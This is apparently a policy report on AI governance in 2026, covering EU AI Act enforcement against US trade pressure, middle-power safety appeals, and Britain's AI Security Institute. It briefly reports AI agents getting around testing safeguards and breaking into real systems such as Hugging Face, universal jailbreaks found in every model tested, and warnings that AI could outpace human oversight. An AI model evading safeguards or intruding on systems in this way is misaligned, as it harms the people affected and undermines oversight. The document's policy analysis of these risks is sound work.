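A large fine on an AI company may lead Washington to stop treating Europe's AI rules separately from its platform rules. Trump complained in July that Europeans take money from American companies, and that complaint would apply equally to a fine on OpenAI or Google. The laws also overlap. When sexual images made with xAI's Grok spread on X in January 2026, the Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act, so Washington could treat an AI case as another platform dispute.

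### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. A tariff that the United States imposed to stop the EU from enforcing the AI Act would closely fit that definition.

Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, the Commission examines a case, and the member states then vote on whether it counts as coercion. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree that it does. The Commission then tries to negotiate. If that fails, the EU can restrict trade in goods and services, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, limit their investments or curb their intellectual property rights. These measures go well beyond tariffs, and journalists often call the instrument a "trade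 bazooka".

The EU's best opportunity to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument came in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs to get his way over Greenland. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that the EU should start the procedure even if no measures followed, because otherwise everyone would conclude that it never would. But most member states were sceptical, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and the Commission wanted majority support before acting, according to The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland*. Trump then backed away from the tariffs. The EU's leaders met on 22 January but did not reach an agreement, according to Radio Moldova's *European leaders split over retaliatory tariffs following Trump's Greenland pivot* (2026).

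The July tariff threat did not change this. In November, *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) still described the obstacle as political rather than technical, and asked whether member states could ever agree to use the instrument.

The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, written mainly with China in mind, offers an explanation. It identifies 27 episodes since 2016 in which another country put economic pressure on EU members. The broadest hit seven countries, and 12 of the EU's 27 members do not appear in any of them. So in every case the targeted countries needed the votes of governments that had not been hit but would share the risk of escalation. The paper proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states vote on the response.

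Washington could retaliate against the AI Act with selective tariffs, avoiding the broad harm that a tariff on all European goods would cause. Section 301 allows it to set tariffs country by country, and Trump's threat in June targeted French wine and champagne. The EU would find it hard to use its strongest measures in an AI dispute, because they would restrict American services that European companies and public offices depend on.

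### When each side gives way: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an American developer has a worldwide turnover of €30 billion and makes a profit of €1 billion a year in Europe. Complying with the EU's safety duties costs it €50 million a year. If it ignores them, the Commission will, with probability *p*, impose the maximum fine of 3% of turnover, which comes to €900 million.

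| The developer's choice | Yearly profit in Europe |
|---|---|
| Comply | €950 million |
| Ignore the rules | €1,000 million − *p* × €900 million |
| Leave Europe | 0 |

The developer will not leave the EU market unless compliance costs more than €1 billion, which is 20 times the assumed cost. It may still not comply, because complying pays only if the chance of the fine is above 50/900, or about 5.6%. More expensive duties need more credible enforcement. If the EU also requires tests that delay each release, at a cost of another €400 million a year, compliance costs €450 million and the chance of the fine has to be above 50%.

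Suppose the EU values the safety it gets from enforcement at €2 billion a year, and American tariffs would cost it €20 billion. If enforcement creates a 15% chance of those tariffs, the expected cost is €3 billion, and the EU seems to lose by enforcing its rules.

That calculation overstates the expected cost of enforcement if the US might impose the tariffs anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance of tariffs even if the EU never enforces the AI Act. Enforcement then adds only five percentage points to the risk, an expected cost of €1 billion, and the EU should go ahead. It should give way only if enforcement raises the chance of tariffs by more than ten points. Trump has threatened Europe over Greenland, digital taxes and factory capacity, so a government could fairly conclude that concessions on AI would do very little to stop the threats. A credible Anti-Coercion Instrument would also strengthen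 the case for enforcement, by making Washington less likely to respond with tariffs.

European politicians are more likely to give way than this calculation suggests. Nobody knows how much harm a test has prevented, and much of the benefit goes to people outside Europe. Tariffs hurt carmakers and winegrowers, who know how much they are losing and will complain to their ministers.

The example also suggests that the EU should first ask for whatever produces the most safety for the least money, such as test results, model access and incident reports. Developers have little reason to ask the White House for help against a duty that costs them €50 million, but a €900 million fine would give them one. If the Commission never fines anyone, however, developers' estimate of *p* will drift towards zero, and even the cheap duties will stop working. Soares reports that researchers and campaigners made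 much the same point to the Commission before August, writing that the regime's credibility depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances".

### Did the EU retreat?

The argument that the EU gave in to Washington starts with the timing. In February 2025, the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The simplification package followed in November, after a year of tariff threats. The EU also narrowed its laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains. The American government responded that the cuts did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

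The other explanation is that Europeans had their own reasons to loosen the rules. In September 2024, two months before Trump's election, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi partly blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weakness in technology in a report to the Commission. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Pressure from businesses also led to the first round of cuts to the supply-chain laws, according to Euronews.

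The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and member states were late in putting national authorities in place. Gao notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement. Some delay would probably have been necessary under any American president.

The EU's choice of which rules to delay is the best evidence that it was not mainly trying to please Washington. The companies had asked for a pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, but the EU delayed only the high-risk rules, which burden thousands of European banks, hospitals and manufacturers. The duties for general-purpose models fall most heavily on a few American developers, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule, ten days after fining Google.

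The two causes may have worked together. A German carmaker that already disliked the AI Act had another reason to complain once its exports were at risk. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) names the Draghi report, the new Trump administration and the success of DeepSeek as reasons why the EU, the United States and China changed position. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and Amazon and Microsoft are among the project's supporters.

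American pressure is also harder to detect in enforcement than in legislation, because a regulator's decision not to open a case leaves almost no public record. The Commission could leave the AI Act unchanged and still avoid a conflict with Washington by questioning companies indefinitely. Its decision on whether to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore be a better test of American influence than the simplification package was. If it opens them, it will be enforcing the safety rules against two of the most important companies in the American economy while Trump's threat of tariffs over the last set of fines still stands.

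## Middle powers as conveners of AI safety cooperation

The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act. Most governments have no such power over American companies, so if they want safer frontier models they have to persuade the companies or each other. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland tried to do this with a one-page appeal, backed mostly by middle powers, that asked for more than any of the summit declarations had.

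### Who counts, and what they want

A middle power here means a state or bloc, other than the United States or China, with real diplomatic or economic weight. Scholars dispute nearly every part of such definitions. Some rank countries by their armies and economies, some look at how governments behave in international institutions, and some accept a government's own description of itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition specific to AI, in which a middle power hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies sell models and how people use them. A developer counts as frontier only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so France and Canada qualify as middle powers although they host Mistral AI and Cohere.

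Which countries are invited depends on how "middle power" is defined. Counting only rich economies would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, although Schwab and colleagues found that both are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in their sample. Many Indians would find the label too modest for a country with 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons. Iceland, which signed the September appeal, has fewer than 400,000 people and isn't a middle power by any measure.

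People who want middle powers to "work together on AI" also mean different things by it. Some want them to convene governments and companies to agree on tests, incident reports and other safety measures. Others want them to pool money, computers and engineers to build their own AI. On 3 December 2026, for example, eight European groups agreed in Paris to collaborate to "win the AI race" (Euronews, *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate*, 2026). And some governments mainly want a good deal on American or Chinese systems. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates reached an agreement with the Trump administration that made large imports of Nvidia chips possible.

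Governments often pursue several of these aims in one document. Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) in November 2026. Their ministers promised to explore joint work on computing infrastructure, military AI, model testing and international governance.

But the aims can conflict. A government bargaining for American chips has a reason not to annoy Washington with safety demands, and one trying to build a national champion may want looser rules for it. Safety work also benefits from wide membership, whereas a group that builds AI together will want to keep its best technology to itself.

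Mark Carney's speech at Davos in January 2026 did more than any other to popularise the idea of a middle-power alliance. It was mostly about dependence. The Canadian prime minister said that the old international order had ruptured and that countries negotiating alone with a hegemon do so from weakness. He wanted middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems. He mentioned AI only briefly, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. He did not mention testing models or reporting accidents. Carney has since signed two statements on AI safety, but his speech is better evidence that middle powers want independence than that they want to lead on safety.

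### What a convener can and cannot do

A middle power that convenes talks chooses the subject and the guests. If it also writes the first draft, it has an advantage, because the others have to argue for each change. It can collect signatures to show companies and hesitant governments that a demand has support. A convener with a good testing institute can also lend staff and methods to countries without one.

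Norway has served as a convener before, hosting the final negotiations in 1997 on the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines after Canada had started the process. Most countries joined the treaty even though the United States, Russia and China did not. Such agreements can weaken, however, as when Finland left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

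A convener cannot force foreign developers to act or participants to keep their promises. This mattered less for landmines, because each member could destroy its own stockpile. But the governments that signed the September appeal have no frontier models to test unless someone else provides them.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, the day before Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), opens with the benefits of AI and then turns to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, a description that fits the July attack on Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI must remain under human direction,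 oversight and control.

They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
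3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The request to companies is odd, since they can promise to test their models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The signatories did not say who should pass a law requiring the tests. The proposal for an institution is more ambitious, but the signatories only asked UN members to "explore" it. An institution would need American consent to verify what happens inside American data centres. If it only called a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, it would still need someone to report the crossing.

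The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the press release for the launch, reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries signed. Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice. Other leaders could still sign the text.

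Stanciuc also listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees. No permanent member of the UN Security Council was among the first signatories. The call therefore began without the countries that train nearly all frontier models and without Britain's experienced testers. Four economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands) control important steps in making AI chips and so could interrupt their supply, but only the Netherlands signed.

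Some absentees may have preferred their own projects. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, a plan he now calls the Manchester Compact. France was about to convene the Security Council.

### The November declaration in Paris

The main follow-up came seven weeks later, on 9 November, when President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace with about 50 participants, many by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration.

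The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety group. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want immediate results.

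The signatories cited the September call as part of their groundwork, alongside the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments at Seoul and the Security Council meeting. So Norway and Finland deserve some of the credit, but the text the signatories signed differs a good deal from the September call.

| | September call | November declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | 9 states and 9 companies, in the Dutch version |
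| Testing | Companies should accept mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories will share information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| New institution | UN members should explore creating one | None proposed |
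| Shutdown | No specific request | Developers will build ways to shut down models they control, including in training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels |

In November the states got companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to sign, but the language was softer, and the word "mandatory" no longer appeared in the passage on testing. The signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but did not specify which country's authorities. If OpenAI takes the phrase to mean American authorities, the commitment adds little.

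The shutdown commitment is useful because it covers models that a company uses only internally, which laws on selling models do not. Two American frontier developers have now told foreign governments that they will be able to shut down such models. Foreign inspectors cannot verify this, though a whistleblower might report that it is false.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories did not agree on a level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

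Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were the only states to sign both texts. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and twelve other countries signed in September but not in November. Some may still sign, because the declaration is open to new endorsements, and some may not have been at the meeting. But a convener will find it hard to build on earlier progress if it has to rebuild its coalition every few weeks.

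Under an agreement between Norway and Britain, Norway's national AI centre and the British AI Security Institute will share methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks. The agreement creates no legal duties, but Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the two governments intend to follow it with a more specific memorandum. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). When Norway announced this, ministers from the region also adopted a statement on relying too heavily on a few digital service providers, so independence is an aim there too.

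### Évian and A Coruña

France had an earlier chance to convene other countries in 2026, as president of the G7. Its leaders met at Évian in mid-June, within days of the American order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. But the G7 works by consensus, whereas in November Macron needed only the consent of those who wanted to sign. Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris declaration, which refers to the AI meeting at Évian as groundwork, while the other G7 members, Germany, Italy and the United States, did not. The G7 seems to have been more useful to France for discussion than for settling rules on testing.

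The REAIM summits on military AI have a longer record. The Netherlands and South Korea started them in 2023, when about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. About 60 countries also endorsed the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the text. The United States and China did not sign.

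The signatories of the non-binding text affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and supported risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted limits but didn't want to be more limited than their adversaries. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had also made some countries hesitate.

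Middle powers kept a serious process going for three years, but lost the support of China, then the United States, and then many other states. Military AI is a hard case because a state that restrains itself may lose a war. Testing whether a commercial chatbot helps users with pathogens carries no such risk. But if allies hesitated to sign a non-binding text because of tensions with Washington, they could also hesitate over agreements on civilian AI.

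### What middle powers have enacted at home

The September signatories asked companies for tests and governments for shared incident reports. Schwab and colleagues show how far middle powers themselves require such tests and reports. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used only primary texts, recorded the absence of a rule as a finding, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

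The study found 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

The gap is widest in testing. Of 136 provisions, six are binding, and only two of those require the company that built the model to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Framework Act. (The paper's abstract incorrectly states that no such requirement exists outside the EU.) Ninety of the provisions let organisations assess themselves. Most name a type of test but don't specify what result would count as a failure.

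Of 127 AI prohibitions, 90 target what people do with AI, 24 target an ability and 13 target an outcome. Only one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking ability, although these are among the dangers governments mention most often at summits.

Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no requirement of their own to report serious incidents. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires model providers to report them. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

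Seven of the countries that signed in September are in the study, as is the EU.

| Signatory | Duty on developers to test models | Duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including Germany | Binding | Binding |
| Australia | Guidance, mostly for government's own use of AI | Guidance |
| Canada | None binding; companies cooperate by agreement | None |
| Kenya | In a bill | Planned |
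| Singapore | Published methods, none binding | Proposed in guidance |
| South Africa | None | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Guidance, strongest for financial firms | None |

In South Africa, the extreme case, Schwab and colleagues found no relevant provision at all, and the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Five months later, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a call for mandatory testing.

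This looks hypocritical, but it can be reasonably defended for model testing. If South Africa alone ordered OpenAI to submit its models for testing, the company might refuse or withhold a product, and South Africans would be no safer. Such a country may sensibly ask for an international rule first. The defence is much weaker for incident reports, because any government can require its own banks, hospitals and ministries to report serious AI failures without AI companies' consent. Schwab and colleagues also argue that governments can close many domestic gaps before reaching an international agreement.

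The study acknowledges that its categories are partly based on EU law, so the EU was bound to do well. It counts each section of a document as one provision, so the totals measure how much governments have written rather than how strict their rules are. Non-binding guidance can also be stronger than it looks. A Japanese expert consulted for the study said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The study leaves out defence and national security, where some of the missing bans may exist in secret. These limitations do not change the main result that most middle powers are asking for something abroad that they have not required at home.

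### The case for middle-power leadership

Supporters start from the premise that middle powers bear risks they have no say over. Australia, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that got into Australian health statistics. This premise is hard to dispute, and it gives these countries a motive to act, though not the means.

They also claim to be more acceptable hosts than either great power. Many governments would suspect that a safety agreement drafted in Washington or Beijing served the interests of the country that drafted it. The September list partly supports this claim, since it includes Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which seldom sign the same documents on technology. But neither great power signed, so there is little evidence yet that a Nordic host can bring the two together.

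Together, middle powers have most of the users of AI, several good testing institutes and the factories that make the best chips, but they can use these assets only if they coordinate. Their legal power is very unevenly spread, and without the EU they would rely mostly on persuasion to influence developers.

The last premise is that voluntary arrangements come to work much like regulation over time. The writer Hodes, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, calls this "convergence through practice": companies make voluntary commitments, testers settle on shared methods, and customers and insurers come to expect them. The European code of practice, backed by the AI Act, is one example. The military summits are a counterexample. On this evidence, voluntary arrangements seem more likely to gain this force when a law or a large customer already backs them, so middle powers that want the November declaration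 to last should probably write parts of it into their own procurement rules.

### Objections from Leicht, Rachman and others

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks this strategy rests on a mistaken view of what middle powers can achieve. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the AI Act has faltered, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. No international instrument can bind an American government that regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Technology rules once spread across borders partly because few senior politicians paid attention to them, which is no longer the case. In his view, trying to constrain frontier development from outside was always marginal and is now counterproductive, and middle powers should concentrate on governing how people use AI in their own countries.

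Leicht's point about attention is probably the most important. A president who threatens tariffs over fines on Google is unlikely to overlook a binding testing regime. He is only partly right about the AI Act, because the EU did not delay the rules for frontier models. Nobody can bind the American government, but the November declaration shows that American companies will make promises to foreign governments without its involvement. Leicht's alternative also has a gap, because rules on use would not have helped Hugging Face, since nobody had deployed the agents that attacked it.

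In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman objects that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote after Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, a summit he called "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling". His worry is understandable, since the three leaders can discuss world affairs without any middle power present.

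Dependence on foreign technology is a stronger objection to some middle-power projects than to others. Building a frontier model requires a great deal of money and chips that Washington can withhold. Running a testing institute requires some good staff and access to models, and a country that relies on foreign AI in its hospitals has more reason than most to learn how it fails. But testers also depend on others, and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access to Mythos because of an American order.

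That episode explains why governments may fear that they will lose access if they criticize the United States. Even so, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, which both rely on American technology, joined the September call. Washington does not appear to have punished anyone for joining, and it sent its Treasury Secretary to the Paris meeting. However, the call committed nobody to do anything, so joining it is only weak evidence that governments are willing to displease Washington. A rule that kept an American model off the market until it passed a foreign test would be much stronger evidence.

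Middle powers also disagree with each other. France and Canada have AI companies to protect, Gulf states want data centres, and many poorer countries care more about affordable access than about rare catastrophes. Carney proposes different coalitions for different problems, which makes sense for AI safety. Testing requires countries with good evaluators, while tracking chips requires Taiwan and South Korea, regardless of their views on whistleblowers. However, small coalitions have less influence, and officials from a country like Norway would have to attend meetings of many coalitions.

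Wilkinson and colleagues, in a Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues also discuss, are pessimistic for another reason. They think that weak institutions, great-power rivalry and private control of information about models block real coordination. In their view, coordination would become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments could build on existing institutions. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. The September call followed a cross-border accident, and in November the signatories turned to the existing network of testing institutes, which includes the American institute. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, much of the value of convening now lies in having agreed methods and contacts ready for a worse accident.

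### Safety rules as gatekeeping

Some governments outside the West worry instead that rich countries will use safety rules to decide who may have advanced AI. This need not involve bad faith. Suppose a model can be sold only after a recognised institute has tested it, and all such institutes are in Europe, North America and East Asia. A start-up in Lagos would then have to pay a foreign laboratory, wait its turn and perhaps hand over its work. Limits on publishing model weights would fall hardest on people who can't afford the closed models. And when a company or government gives a powerful model only to "trusted" partners, as happened with Mythos, most of the countries left out are likely to be poor.

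India has particular reason to be wary. After its first nuclear test, in 1974, a group of exporting countries set up controls on nuclear technology that restricted India's access for decades. The exporters described the controls as non-proliferation, but many Indians saw the group as a club protecting its privileges. India has signed neither the September call nor the November declaration, though there is no evidence that this history is the reason.

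The fear also has a basis in who writes the rules. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members, so none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for the treaty as observers in 2025, after the text was finished.

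Norway and Finland seem to have anticipated the complaint. In their call, they ask governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI, and they ask for trusted evaluation in every region. This may have helped win over Kenya and South Africa. In November the signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository that could hold both results and testing tools. They also acknowledged the danger of removing safeguards from open models, but wanted to preserve the benefits of publishing weights.

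A public repository would let an evaluator in Nairobi repeat a test designed in London, but she would also need a model to test, a computer to run it on and a salary. Neither text includes funding for these.

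## Britain as host and technical evaluator

Britain already has the model access, computers and paid staff that an evaluator in Nairobi would need. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American frontier models, often before release, even though Britain has a much smaller market than the EU and only one leading developer, Google DeepMind. If good testers give a country influence over companies it can't command, other middle-sized countries have a fairly cheap way to take part in AI safety coordination. But in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, and AISI lost early access for 17 days. Two months later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a global agreement on AI safety.

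### The AI Security Institute

In February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This brought it closer to American priorities, but its work changed less than the new name suggested. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

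AISI is large for a body of its kind. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which would put AISI's at about $80 million. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The government's latest budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, but the money must also pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI's share is unclear.

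*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than companies do, and reports that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This lets AISI influence how other countries test models without a formal agreement. In 2026 it also agreed to work more closely with Australia and Germany.

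The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises the institute's first two years of testing. Its staff set models hacking tasks, compared the models' laboratory plans in chemistry and biology with those of PhD-level experts, and checked whether the models had the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by late 2025. For every system they tested, the staff also found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, though newer safeguards took longer to beat.

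AISI assessed Anthropic's Mythos soon after its announcement in April 2026 and found it substantially more capable than earlier models. Ministers drew on this finding in an open letter warning business leaders about cyberattacks (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). In early May the European Commission still had no access to Mythos, even though the EU has a binding AI law and a market of 450 million people. This is the best evidence that technical skill can get a government access that market size does not. Anthropic had a practical reason to give AISI access, since AISI could tell it things it wanted to know about its model.

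The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with those of closed models. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So when AISI finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed American model, defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

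### What happens if a company refuses

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets models through agreements with developers, and no British law obliges them to share one. If a company declines, AISI can wait for the release and test the model like any other customer, but by then criminals can use it too. The institute can also tell ministers, who can complain in public. If AISI does get the model early and finds a serious fault, the company still decides whether to fix it or delay the release.

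In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. It said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee found ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to demand access to a model, require incident reports and halt a release.

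Parliament could give AISI or a regulator two powers. A right of access would let officials demand a copy of a model or a connection to it, and fine any company that sells in Britain and refuses. A right of inspection would also cover models that the company uses only internally. Britain could apply both rights to Google DeepMind's staff in London, but could apply only the right of access to OpenAI and Anthropic, as a condition of selling in Britain.

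There is a reasonable case for leaving AISI without legal powers, but it depends on developers' goodwill lasting, and in September the American government showed that it could interrupt that goodwill. Developers now show AISI's staff unreleased models and discuss how the safeguards work, partly because nothing they tell testers can lead to a fine. If it could, companies would involve their lawyers and might hand over only what the law required. The EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, has complained that companies are slow to share information.

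### Seventeen days

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Officials wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners saw them, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) noted that the news came only days after Burnham had met Trump.

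The administration had been moving in this direction for months. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it put export controls on two Anthropic models in June and was choosing which companies could use new ones by July. A government can reasonably want to know first what its own companies have built. Britain objects to the timing, because testers who see a model only after its release find flaws too late for the developer to fix them before the public is exposed.

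On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, and interpreted this as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. The reason for the change is unclear. Burnham or the companies may have asked for it, and American agencies may also have missed AISI's help, given how small their own institute is.

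AISI's access now depends on consent from the developer and, in practice, from the White House. In June the White House used export controls, which are legally binding, but in September a request was apparently enough, because the companies had no legal duty to Britain that gave them grounds to decline. If Britain had had a right of access, OpenAI could have answered that British law required it to share the model, and Washington would have had to issue a formal order against an ally or let the matter drop. Such a law would not have guaranteed access, but it would have made refusal harder. It would also have given the administration a new reason to threaten tariffs.

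### The letter of 29 November

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), AISI's directors warned Burnham about companies that use AI to build their next models. The next day he read parts of the four-page letter to a committee of senior MPs and then published it. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors saw evidence that this use of AI is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

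Their main conclusion, about which they said they "remain highly uncertain", was that on the current course the abilities of AI systems could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter included OpenAI's estimate that the work its research agents did in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

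Burnham was less guarded than his advisers. He told the MPs that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months and that the world was near a dangerous tipping point. A cyberattack, apparently aided by AI tools, had just forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the country's cyber security centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

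### Four guardrails and a compact

Burnham then proposed four principles, which his office calls guardrails, for an international agreement. He wants G20 leaders to sign the agreement as the "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the guardrails. The right-hand column below is an estimate of how far Britain could get by itself.

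| Guardrail | What Britain could do alone |
|---|---|
| Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Pay for research and test the models it can get |
| Transparency: developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Require reports from companies that operate in Britain |
| Verification: independent experts check how developers manage risks | Require it of DeepMind in London; elsewhere, only if the company agrees |
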